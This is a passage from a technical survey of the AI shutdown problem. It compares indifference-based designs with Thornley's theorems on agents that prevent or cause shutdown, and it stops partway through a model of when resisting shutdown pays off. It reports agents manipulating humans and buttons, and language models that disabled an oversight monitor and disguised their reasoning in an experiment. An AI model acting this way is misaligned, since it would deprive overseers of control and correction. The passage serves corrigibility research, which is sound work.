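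Both of Audere's conditions are open to dispute. A commenter described an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence by medical means. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that makes people smarter but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans leave almost no chance that anyone will press the shutdown button, and the virus gets results sooner, so the sane pure bets condition requires the AI to prefer the virus. The condition goes wrong here because it depends only on the probability of a press, and the two plans make a press unlikely for very different reasons.

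The weak indifference condition has its own flaw. Suppose a wheel will stop on 0, 5 or 10 with equal chances and pay the agent that amount, and a device will press the shutdown button if the wheel stops on 0. The average payoff is 0 with a press and 7.5 without one. For a fee of 0.1, the agent can reset the device so that it also presses the button on a 5. The averages become 2.4 and 9.9. Both rise because the 5 has moved from the better group to the worse one, so the condition requires the agent to pay, even though paying only raises its chance of being shut down from 1/3 to 2/3. As in the example of the coin and the arm, the problem is that the press is a sign of how the wheel stopped. This flaw doesn't affect the proof, and in the war story the event itself decides who wins the bet. But a design can violate the condition without being faulty.

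### Setting the button by intervention

The commenter who described the virus concluded that a solution needs counterfactuals, and other people had already worked on one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a rule they call causal indifference, which they credit to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In their model a human asks for shutdown instead of pressing a button. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

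E[N | do(no request)] + E[S | do(request)]

Here E stands for expected value, and "do" is the usual notation in causal modelling for setting something by an outside intervention. The 2015 agent conditions on nobody pressing the button, which may be evidence that a coin landed heads. An agent using "do" supposes instead that something holds the button up regardless, which is no evidence about the coin.

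The agent therefore gains nothing by building the arm. The coin still lands heads half the time when the button is held up, so N is worth 5 on average whether the agent builds the arm or just watches. The agent also prefers crane software that obeys the button, which scores 99 + 50 = 149, to software that ignores it, which scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The correction in the 2015 formula cancelled the −1,000, but nothing cancels it here. This agent therefore prepares for shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens.

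Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for this rule, their Proposition 17. It concerns a property they call shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- The agent is obedient: if the human requests shutdown, it certainly shuts down, along with any subagents.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, which means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the agent continues.
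- It is cautious: shutting it down would not leave people worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Let S be a penalty of k for failing to shut down. The proposition assumes that at least one obedient plan exists and that, once k is large enough, the plans the rule selects are cautious and ensure vigilance. It concludes that for some k, the rule selects a shutdown instructable plan.

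The proof relies on a large enough penalty, k. Let m be the largest absolute value that expected N can take. A plan that fails to shut down with probability p after a request scores at most m − kp, while an obedient plan scores at least −m. The obedient plan therefore scores higher whenever k is greater than 2m/p. For example, if m is 100 and p is 0.01, k has to exceed 20,000. The model contains finitely many plans, so a single k is large enough for all of them.

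Carey and Everitt prove a similar result for utility indifference, but it assumes the agent can still obey after whichever first action it prefers. This assumption fails for an agent that has built cranes nobody can stop. For causal indifference, it is enough that some obedient plan exists, and the agent will then avoid first actions that make obedience impossible.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about vigilance, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which that assumption fails. A human wants the agent to shut down in half of all cases and asks it to in exactly those cases, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulating the human also earns the agent a small task reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human and then obey whatever request they receive. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down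 would have given 0. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to manipulate people to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, but it doesn't remove any other incentive to manipulate them.

Taylor identified a different drawback in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). The agent plans for situations that will almost never occur, so it forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend. If people want to shut the agent down but can't press the button, they may resort to bombs, and an agent that imagines the button staying unpressed has to plan for that. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs in that case would be a brittle fix.

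Carey and Everitt also describe a design that needs no assumption about indifference. The agent maximises its reward subject to being obedient, cautious and sure of the human's vigilance. However, the definitions of caution and vigilance refer to what the human really values. They point out that anyone who could specify those values could build an agent to pursue them, and would have much less need of a shutdown request.

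### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman keeps the 2015 idea of compensating the agent but calculates the compensation at a different point. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives

V(N) − V(S)

where V(N) is the reward it could have expected from that moment on if it had kept pursuing its task, and V(S) is the reward it can expect under the shutdown function. Both values start from the world as it is when the press happens. The 2015 correction averages over all the cases in which nobody presses the button, which is why the arm pays off. If the coin has landed tails and the arm presses the button, Holtman's agent gets what it could have had by carrying on after tails, which is nothing.

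In the car factory, this agent builds petrol cars for six steps, until people press the button, and then switches to electric ones. It doesn't lobby, even when one lobbying action could move the button press by five steps.

Holtman proves that until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as if N were its only goal, and from then on exactly as if S were. The proof requires that the agent can keep its reward function intact without losing reward, and that neither its rewards nor the physics of its world depend on which reward function it currently has. In this model the reward function is part of the world and could be altered, so the agent has a reason to protect it. In one simulation, though, a cat appears and offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction, and the agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the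 agent holds out for about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead it to devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites and would make it easy to blackmail.

The agent also makes poor investments, because it plans as if its task will continue after the button is pressed. At step six, just before people press the button, it stops production to build a faster petrol line that it will never use, and so loses ten cars, worth 20. In another simulation, an outside process will wreck the equipment for electric cars at step ten. The agent could prevent this at step three by giving up one petrol car, but it doesn't, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then nothing.

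Holtman corrects this with a large penalty that applies whenever an agent pursuing S from that point on would do too badly. The penalty makes the agent give up the one car and stops it from building a second petrol line that nobody can switch off. It doesn't cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because S counts only finished cars. For such cases Holtman relies on the agent's ordinary interest in keeping control of what it builds, so the claim to meet the rule about subagents rests partly on an expectation about how advanced agents behave.

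### Hudson's transformation

Hudson starts from a different observation: an agent interferes with a button because that is how it avoids shutdown, and it would not bother if it could simply say no. The corrigibility transformation gives the agent a free option to refuse any shutdown or change of goal. It then rewards every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

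reward = (expected task reward from this action if the agent refuses) + (bonus if it accepts)

Suppose an agent is heading for a target, and going there directly is worth 10 if it refuses all requests to shut down. It could first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal, which costs time and brings the value down to 9. With a bonus of 1, the four options score as follows:

| | Refuses shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
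|---|---|---|
| Goes directly | 10 | 11 |
| Disables the signal first | 9 | 10 |

The agent accepts, and it makes no detour because the prediction already assumes that it can refuse without penalty. The transformed agent also cares only about the reward for its current action, which it gets after choosing the action but before carrying it out. So it has no later rewards to protect, and it can't raise the current one by tampering with its goal.

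Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent would act the same way even if it were certain that authorised changes would leave that goal in place. Theorem 3.1 states that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided the original goal places no value on the agent having a particular goal. It also states that the agent does as well at its task as the original agent would until somebody asks for a change. This assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance at the original task.

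An extension deals with subagents by penalising every action that creates an agent without the same property. Hudson makes the large assumption that we already have a list of those actions. Another weakness is that the transformation discourages an agent from disabling a shutdown signal only if doing so has some disadvantage for the agent.

Hudson presented the work, which included several experiments, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to cross a square that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible. Four other designs accepted shutdown less than 10% of the time, including one that was rewarded four times as much for accepting shutdown as for reaching the target.

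In the other notable experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt also explained how to disable the monitor, the models disabled it in 73% of tasks. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about as often, as intended, because the design leaves the original task unchanged.

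The fall to 1% may show little more than that the models follow instructions, because the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Hudson did not train any model on a transformed goal and leaves that to future work.

### How each design ranks Audere's four bets

Any agent without circular preferences has to break one of Audere's conditions, and the four bets show which. Let "Northland wins" stand for "nobody presses the button", and suppose the payoffs arrive whether or not the agent is still running, like the paperclips in the sealed container. Each design then gives the actions these values:

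| Action | 2015 correction | Causal indifference | Holtman and Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 2015 agent counts only the payoff without a press. The causally indifferent agent adds the payoffs with and without a press. Its column assumes that S and N assign the bet the same value; if S rewards only shutting down, the column is the same as the 2015 agent's. Holtman's and Hudson's agents plan as if their task will continue after a press, but they still use the true probability of a press, so their column is the expected utility.

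Both the 2015 agent and the causally indifferent one prefer NN to NS, although NS is worth 0.7 more on average. They give up sane pure bets. The 2015 agent's loss has no limit, as the million-paperclip example shows. A causally indifferent agent whose S also counts paperclips would turn that bet down, since 1 − 1,000,000 is negative. But it still ignores the odds, so it would refuse a bet that wins 3 without a press and loses 4 with one, even if the chance of a press were only 1%.

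Holtman's and Hudson's agents also refuse the paperclip bet, but they prefer NS to SS, although SS yields more whether or not somebody presses the button. Once they have bet on a press, they will give something up to cause one. They violate the weak indifference condition, and with it the second of Thornley's requirements, whenever the press itself affects something they value. If a press freed electricity for the task, for instance, they would have a reason to provoke one. This does not contradict the proofs. Hudson's definition of corrigibility concerns only whether the agent's goal survives, and Holtman says that the correction does not cancel a separate reason to press or disable the button. In one of Holtman's simulations, a 1% gain in output for a single step was enough to make the agent press or disable the button.

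These two kinds of agent also bet badly when judged by what they produce, because both will invest in equipment that a likely shutdown would make useless. Audere recommends choosing a violation deliberately and keeping its effects within known limits. Wasted investment fits that advice fairly well, because people can estimate how much would be wasted. The agent's incentive to provoke a button press is harder to limit, because designers would have to ensure that pressing the button changes nothing else that matters to the agent's task.

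## Agents that do not maximise expected utility: discrimination between trajectories

The 2015 theorems and Turner's result apply to agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function or a reward. Audere's theorem applies to many other agents, but it shows only that two desirable conditions conflict, not that an agent will tamper with its button. A designer might therefore hope to avoid these results by building an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, or one that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button.

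There is a good case for considering agents that do not maximise expected utility. The most capable AI systems emerge from automated trial and error, without anyone writing a utility function into them, and their preferences may not fit expected utility theory. Some philosophers also reject the theory's axioms as standards of good reasoning. Lara Buchak, for example, defends rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

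Thornley describes his theorems as more general than those of 2015 in two respects. Their conditions are weaker, so they apply to more agents. The theorems also specify when an agent will act on an incentive to manipulate the button. Soares and colleagues prove that one action has a higher expected utility than another, whereas Thornley proves which action the agent will choose. The 2015 agent also takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, which narrows this second difference. But the 2015 proofs compare a manipulative action with a single default, so they don't rule out a third action that is better than both.

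### A choice that affects only the button

The First Theorem is about what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent has three actions:

| Action | Chance of a press | Chance in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent: try to stop the button being pressed | f | 0.1 |
| Leave: do nothing to the button | g | 0.3 |
| Cause: try to get the button pressed | h | 0.8 |

The only requirement on the chances is that f < g < h. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it keeps running. Its action changes only the chance of a press, so it gives up nothing by manipulating the button.

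Designers want an agent with no preference among these three actions. An agent that keeps the chance of a press constant in every situation is different, and would be dangerous. That chance changes mainly because of how people react, so such an agent might get rid of the people.

In the fact-finding example, the agent finds 8 facts if somebody presses the button and 20 if nobody does. A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, so each outcome has three versions, one each for Leave, Prevent and Cause. For example, short(Leave) is the trajectory in which the agent chooses Leave and somebody presses the button, and long(Leave) is the one in which it chooses Leave and nobody presses it. In Thornley's general version, each of these can be a lottery instead of a single trajectory.

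### The six conditions

Write X ≽ Y if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y if it is indifferent. The expression 0.7X + 0.3Y stands for a lottery that gives X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3. The First Theorem has six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence*: if X ≽ Y when the agent chooses from one set of options, then X ≽ Y whatever set it chooses from. Adding a third option never changes how it compares the other two.
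2. *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, after each action and with the button pressed or unpressed, and uses these predictions to work out what each action gives. For example, it takes Leave to give g short(Leave) + (1 − g) long(Leave). It needs to think only one step ahead.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: if two trajectories t and t′ differ only in what the agent did in shutdown-influencing states, then t ~ t′. The agent may care a great deal whether somebody presses the button, but not whether it tried to influence the press.
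4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if X ~ Y, the agent doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other. For instance, 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
5. *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
6. *Better Chances*: for any probabilities p > q, X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of X, and it prefers a higher chance of X only if it prefers X.

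An agent that maximises expected utility automatically satisfies conditions 4 to 6, but an agent can satisfy all six conditions without a utility function, because the list doesn't include Completeness.

### The First Theorem and its proof

The theorem states that any agent satisfying the six conditions behaves as follows in a shutdown-influencing state:

- If it prefers long to short after some action, it is shutdown-averse and reliably chooses Prevent.
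- If it prefers short to long after some action, it is shutdown-seeking and reliably chooses Cause.

Suppose the fact-finder prefers long(Prevent), with its 20 facts, to short(Prevent), with 8. The proof has five steps.

1. The three short trajectories contain the same 8 facts and differ only in how the agent treated the button. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, it is indifferent between them. For the same reason, it is indifferent between the three long ones. (If they are lotteries, condition 4 extends this from the trajectories to the lotteries.)
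2. The agent therefore has long(Leave) ~ long(Prevent) ≻ short(Prevent) ~ short(Leave). By Transitivity, it prefers long(Leave) to short(Leave).
3. By Better Chances, it prefers 0.9 long(Leave) + 0.1 short(Leave) to 0.7 long(Leave) + 0.3 short(Leave).
4. No action gives the preferred lottery in step 3, which combines the probabilities of Prevent with the trajectories of Leave. But by condition 4 the agent is indifferent between that lottery and 0.9 long(Prevent) + 0.1 short(Prevent). By Transitivity, it prefers this new lottery to 0.7 long(Leave) + 0.3 short(Leave).
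5. By Backward Induction, these two lotteries are what the agent expects from Prevent and from Leave, so it prefers Prevent to Leave. With 0.2 in place of 0.7, the same argument shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause. Since an agent reliably avoids an action when it strictly prefers another available one, it chooses Prevent.

Option Set Independence lets the proof use comparisons like the one in step 3, which involve a lottery the agent is never offered. An agent that prefers short to long chooses Cause by the same reasoning in reverse.

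The agent would still reliably choose Prevent even if the numbers were 8 and 9 instead of 8 and 20, and Prevent lowered the chance of a press only from 30% to 29.9%. Manipulation has no downside for the agent, so any preference is enough. The third condition might sound reassuring, but it is part of the reason, because an agent that doesn't care whether it has tampered with its button will tamper for the slightest benefit.

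The preferences have to be strict, however. Thorstad restates Better Chances in a weaker form, in which an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers a higher chance of X. This form implies only that the agent weakly prefers Prevent, so it might still choose Leave.

The First Theorem is also narrower than the 2015 results in one respect, because those results allow for manipulation that sets back the agent's task. For example, the 2015 agent with a shutdown payoff of 9 preferred that the button not be pressed, but manipulation would have set back its task too much to be worthwhile. The theorem doesn't apply to that agent. Thornley deals with such setbacks in his Third Theorem.

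It also does not apply to an agent that prefers neither outcome. Because Better Chances works in both directions, the six conditions imply that an agent with no preference between long(Leave) and short(Leave) also has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. Such an agent has no reason to manipulate the button, but also no reason not to, so it might choose Prevent at random.

### How rarely an agent can lack a preference

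An agent that never preferred either outcome to the other would escape the First Theorem. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent without gaps in its preferences can lack such a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and states that if the agent has no preference between two lotteries X and Y, then it prefers to Y anything it prefers to X, and ranks below Y anything it ranks below X.

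Completeness rules out a gap, so X ~ Y. Suppose Z ≻ X. Then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y, so Z ≽ Y by Transitivity. If Y ≽ Z also held, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z would give X ≽ Z, which contradicts Z ≻ X. So Z ≻ Y. The other cases work the same way.

This is a standard fact about complete and transitive rankings, which sort all options into levels. Two options on the same level compare in the same way with everything else. The theorem matters here because it connects preferences between same-length trajectories to preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

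Thornley's example is a fact-finding agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. At each length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent had no preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and either of the long ones with 3 and 4 facts, it would value all three equally. But it prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the long one with 3. So each short trajectory can be tied with at most one long one, and vice versa. The agent therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30.

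How the preferences divide depends on how the agent weighs length against facts:

| How the agent ranks trajectories | No preference | Prefers the long one | Prefers the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| By facts alone | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| By facts, plus half a fact for a long trajectory | 0 | 21 | 15 |
| By facts, plus two facts for a long trajectory | 4 | 26 | 6 |

Suppose an agent also satisfies the conditions of the First Theorem, and pressing the shutdown button would replace a long trajectory with a short one. The agent then chooses Prevent if it prefers the long trajectory and Cause if it prefers the short one. An agent that cares only about facts reaches the limit of 6, but adding a bonus worth half a fact removes every tie.

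Suppose an agent strictly ranks n short trajectories among themselves and does the same for n long ones. There are n² pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent lacks a preference in at most n of them, or 1/n of the total. With 100 trajectories of each length, that is at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches a similar conclusion from the agent's behaviour. It considers an agent that prefers outcome A2 to outcome A1, but should not spend resources to move between either of them and a third outcome, B1. If the agent were indifferent between B1 and each of A1 and A2, it would also be indifferent between A1 and A2, which contradicts its preference for A2. This behaviour therefore requires a preferential gap, which an ordinary expected-utility maximiser does not have.

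### Why usefulness seems to require discrimination

The 36 pairs are a problem only if designers need an agent that discriminates between trajectories. Thornley argues that they do need one, at least for trajectories of the same length. If an agent did not generally prefer more facts to fewer, nobody could rely on it to choose a plan that finds more facts. He calls the example "unduly precise", since a useful agent need not rank every pair this way, but he expects the lesson to hold for agents with roughly such preferences.

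If the fact-finder distinguishes only between few facts (0, 1 or 2) and many (3, 4 or 5), it can lack a preference in the 9 pairs where both trajectories have few facts and the 9 where both have many, which is 18 of the 36 pairs. More generally, an agent that sorts the trajectories of each length into k equally large levels can lack a preference in at most 1/k of the pairs. Reducing discrimination is therefore a possible escape, but it makes the agent less useful. With one level, the fact-finder need never have a preference about the button, but it will settle for 0 facts as readily as for 5.

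Thornley says the theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause a button press. "Suggest" is the right word because several steps are informal. The theorems don't define usefulness, and counting pairs of trajectories doesn't show how often an agent will face each pair. If the button were pressed only where the agent was indifferent, its other preferences would do no harm. That seems unlikely, since carrying on usually lets an agent achieve more, but this judgement about the world isn't part of the proof.

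Real situations may also differ from a shutdown-influencing state, where the only effect of manipulation is to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The framework also treats a trained system as if it had probabilities and preferences and never took an action when it strictly preferred another. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may fit this description only approximately. Thorstad's main objection, that an agent's preferences may change once a person asks it to stop, concerns another step in applying the theorem to real agents.

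### Testing the conditions

We can now ask Thornley's two questions about each condition: could designers train a useful agent to violate it, and would violating it keep the agent shutdownable?

An agent that violated Backward Induction would not be useful, because it would not think even one step ahead. It might see no reason to jam its button, but it would also see no reason to make most other preparations. Some theorists, including Ken Binmore, reject backward induction as a general theory of rational choice over time. That dispute helps a designer little, because the proof assumes only one step of foresight.

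Thornley thinks an agent must satisfy Better Chances to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. An agent that preferred 20 facts to 8 but did not want a better chance of 20 would have no reason to take precautions. Some less extreme agents also violate the condition, including some that follow a rule like Buchak's. Suppose an agent values an option by starting with its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of getting it. If somebody presses the button, the agent will have exactly 8 facts. If nobody does, it has an equal chance of 0 or 40. It values continuing at 0.5² × 40 = 10 and shutting down at 8, so it prefers that nobody press the button.

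If the chance of a press is c, the agent has a (1 + c)/2 chance of at least 8 facts and a (1 − c)/2 chance of 40. It values the whole lottery at

8 × ((1 + c)/2)² + 32 × ((1 − c)/2)²

The table gives the results for two shutdown-influencing states:

| Chances of a press under Prevent, Leave and Cause | Value of Prevent | Value of Leave | Value of Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
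| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

In the second state, the agent chooses Cause although it prefers that nobody press the button. Continuing is a gamble, and when a press is already likely, the agent prefers to be more certain of its 8 facts. It escapes the First Theorem but still manipulates the button. If continuing were certain to bring 20 facts, the agent would again want the better chance and would choose Prevent. So an agent can depart from expected utility without becoming safer.

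Thornley thinks it may be possible to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or condition 4, but he doesn't see how this would keep them shutdownable. In the First Theorem, these conditions are mostly used to infer a preference about one version of a trajectory from a preference about another, such as from long(Prevent) to long(Leave). Blocking that inference doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to leave the button alone.

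Violating Transitivity looks like a more promising way round the Second Theorem. An agent could be indifferent between every short trajectory and every long one, but prefer more facts to fewer at each length. It would have no preferential gaps, but its indifference would not be transitive. The difficulty arises when a fair coin decides whether the trajectory is short or long, and the agent must choose between a plan that finds 5 facts either way and one that finds none. The agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 5 facts and a long one with 0, and between a long one with 5 and a short one with 0. Condition 4 lets us make both replacements at once, so the agent is indifferent between the two plans. To be useful when it doesn't know how long it will run, it would have to violate condition 4 as well.

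Option Set Independence is a more serious candidate. People seem to violate it in ordinary life. For example, a polite guest may refuse the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. The economist Amartya Sen challenged the condition as a requirement of rationality. Thornley also classes Armstrong's utility indifference as a violation, which is puzzling at first because the corrected agent appears to maximise an ordinary utility function.

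This happens because the correction, which *Proper value learning through indifference* describes as compensating the agent in utility, depends on what the agent could have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose the only job available without a press is worth 1. The correction then makes shutdown worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between shutdown and the job. If a second job worth 2 becomes available, the correction raises the value of shutdown to 2, and the agent prefers shutdown to the first job. Adding a third option has changed the agent's preference between the same two outcomes.

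This is how the agent avoids the Second Theorem. It can be indifferent between shutdown and whichever job is best at the time, even though it prefers one job to the other. It doesn't violate Option Set Independence in every choice, because by Theorem 4 of the 2015 paper, its ranking of any two first actions doesn't depend on which other first actions are available, as long as its later options stay the same. Thornley thinks violating the condition shows some promise, but he points to the failures the 2015 paper found, such as the coin and the arm. So a useful agent can violate Option Set Independence, but the best-known way of doing so doesn't keep it shutdownable.

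An agent trained to dislike tampering would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but as Thornley argues, nobody can yet verify such a dislike. The remaining option is to give up Completeness. If the agent has a preferential gap between short and long trajectories, rather than being indifferent between them, condition 4 permits none of the replacements that made the coin-toss agent useless. The First Theorem doesn't apply either, because the agent prefers neither outcome to the other.

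## Making manipulation costly, or the agent impatient

The First Theorem covers only manipulation that uses none of the agent's resources. Real interference takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task. An agent will therefore leave its button alone if it would lose more by interfering than it would gain, as with the 2015 agent whose shutdown payoff was 9.

Designers could rely on this comparison by making interference difficult, for example by guarding the button well. They could also make the agent impatient, so that it places little value on anything it would do after avoiding shutdown. Neither escape requires the agent to have a special attitude to its button, and impatience looks fairly easy to produce. Thornley suggests training a fact-finding agent with lower rewards for facts it finds later.

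Several formal results about resisting shutdown also apply only to patient agents. Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 theorem starts with a reward function that favours shutting down in an unfamiliar situation. It then swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, shutting down is no longer the best choice, but as Thorstad explains, this follows only if the agent discounts the future lightly enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a similar result by Turner and colleagues for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run.

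### Patience as a trade between two steps

Thornley's Third Theorem drops the assumption that the agent can manipulate the button without setting back its goals. A number called a utility measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. For the fact-finder, this is the number of facts it finds in that step. Under *Pareto Indifference*, the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and somebody presses the button at the same step in both. A list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ then contains everything about a trajectory that matters to the agent.

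A perfectly patient agent doesn't mind when it receives its utility, so it is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. The theorem requires much less patience than this. Its condition compares three trajectories that differ at only two steps, and its conclusion compares two of them with a fourth, in which somebody presses the button:

| Name | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
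| Invest | ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ | ⟨15, 32, c⟩ |
| Run | ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ | ⟨20, 20, c⟩ |
| Spend | ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ | ⟨25, 8, c⟩ |
| Stop | ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ | ⟨20, shutdown⟩ |

Here a, b and c are sequences of utilities, which can be empty, as a and b are in the example, and e is greater than zero. In Invest, the agent gives up e at the earlier step and gains ke at the later one. In Spend, it gains e early and loses le later.

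*Patience* is the condition that the agent prefers Invest to Run and Run to Spend. *Minimal Patience* requires this for at least one choice of the values. In the example, e is 5, and k and l are both 2.4. An agent that values one fact now as much as two at the next step satisfies Patience here, because it prefers 12 facts later to 5 now.

Thornley argues that a useful agent must satisfy Patience for many choices of the values. An agent without even Minimal Patience would always grab as much as it could at the next step. Each action begins a new step, so steps may be very short, and he expects such an agent to look as if it were "flailing wildly".

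### The Third Theorem and its three cases

The theorem covers any agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity. It states that for every choice of the values for which Patience holds, at least one of the following is true:

- The agent prefers Invest to Stop. It will accept e less at the earlier step on a trajectory where nobody presses the button at the later one.
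- The agent prefers Stop to Spend. It will accept e less at the earlier step on a trajectory where somebody does press it.

By Completeness, the agent has no preferential gap between Run and Stop, which leaves three cases.

1. *The agent prefers Run to Stop.* By Patience it prefers Invest to Run, so by Transitivity it prefers Invest to Stop. In the example, it would rather find 15 facts and then 32 than find 20 and shut down.
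2. *The agent prefers Stop to Run.* By Patience it prefers Run to Spend, so it prefers Stop to Spend. It would rather find 20 facts and shut down than find 25 and then 8.
3. *The agent is indifferent between Run and Stop.* It prefers Invest to Run, so it also prefers Invest to Stop. It prefers Run to Spend, so it also prefers Stop to Spend. Both conclusions hold.

The third case shows that balancing one long trajectory exactly against shutdown doesn't help, because the balance fails as soon as the agent can trade utility between steps. Armstrong's correction avoids this by changing the value of shutdown along with the agent's options, which violates Option Set Independence.

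A more patient agent needs a smaller later gain to make up for each unit it gives up, so k and l can be smaller. It will therefore accept a larger sacrifice, e, for the same later gain, ke. For a later gain of 12 facts, the agent in the example will give up almost 6 now, and a perfectly patient agent will give up almost 12.

### Fifty facts now or 101 later

Thornley applies this reasoning to the fact-finder. Suppose the agent treats a final step with no facts as no better or worse than having shut down one step earlier. It is then indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, which Thornley regards as a low standard of usefulness. Then:

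⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩

By Transitivity, the agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101 facts instead. Thornley infers that it would use everything it could have used to find those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

His theorem has no discount factor, but adding one gives a price for each degree of patience. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a fact for each step the agent has to wait for it. Shutdown is worth 0, and an agent that is still running at the second step finds 101 facts and then stops. These figures are an illustration, not Thornley's:

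| Discount factor γ | Most facts it will forgo to be sure of avoiding shutdown | Most it will forgo to cut the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 18.2 |

The middle column is γ × 101. The last column assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so an attempt that lowers the chance of a press by 0.2 is worth a fifth as much. To be useful by Thornley's standard, the agent must prefer 101 facts later to 50 now, which requires a discount factor above 50/101, or about 0.495.

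### What the agent is paying for

In the theorem, an agent that makes the sacrifice by choosing Invest over Stop keeps running, and also gets a later gain that Run doesn't offer. In the third case, this gain is its only reason to make the sacrifice. The fact-finder gives up 5 facts because it will then find 32. It is indifferent between shutting down after finding 20 facts and going on to find 20 more, so it wouldn't give up even one fact just to keep running and find those 20.

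The proof also doesn't depend on anything special about shutdown. The agent ranks Invest above Spend and has no preferential gaps, so every other trajectory must rank below Invest or above Spend, whether or not it contains a button press. Thornley's example with 101 facts illustrates the danger better, provided that any agent still running at the second step would find the facts. In that case, the agent gives up 50 facts purely to stay on.

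The theorem also concerns preferences between trajectories, not the actions available to the agent. A fact-finder that prefers Invest to Stop will leave the button alone if no action leads to Invest, or if preventing a press would mean giving up at least 60 facts when it is willing to give up only 50.5. Thornley allows for this by writing that the preferences "suggest" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. The Third Theorem therefore leaves both escapes open, but shows what each would require.

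Making interference difficult enough to deter the agent is harder than it sounds, because the agent will look for the easiest method. A strong lock on the button doesn't help if the agent can talk people out of pressing it. Thornley adds that a patient agent will often be willing to spend a lot of resources just to find new methods. If people could train the agent to be averse to touching the button, that would be a further deterrent.

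### The price over a long run

The examples so far involve only one later step, but an agent may have a long working life to protect. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns the same reward at every step while it runs. At each step, people shut it down with probability p. The agent can instead stop work for one step, pay a cost C, and remove the risk of shutdown permanently. Measured in units of one step's reward, its two options are worth:

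- carrying on: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- resisting: γ/(1 − γ) − C

The first value adds up the rewards of all future steps, each multiplied by the chance that the agent is still running. The second starts one step late because the agent earns nothing while it resists. Resisting is worthwhile if C is less than

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Saklakov calculates this limit for several agents:

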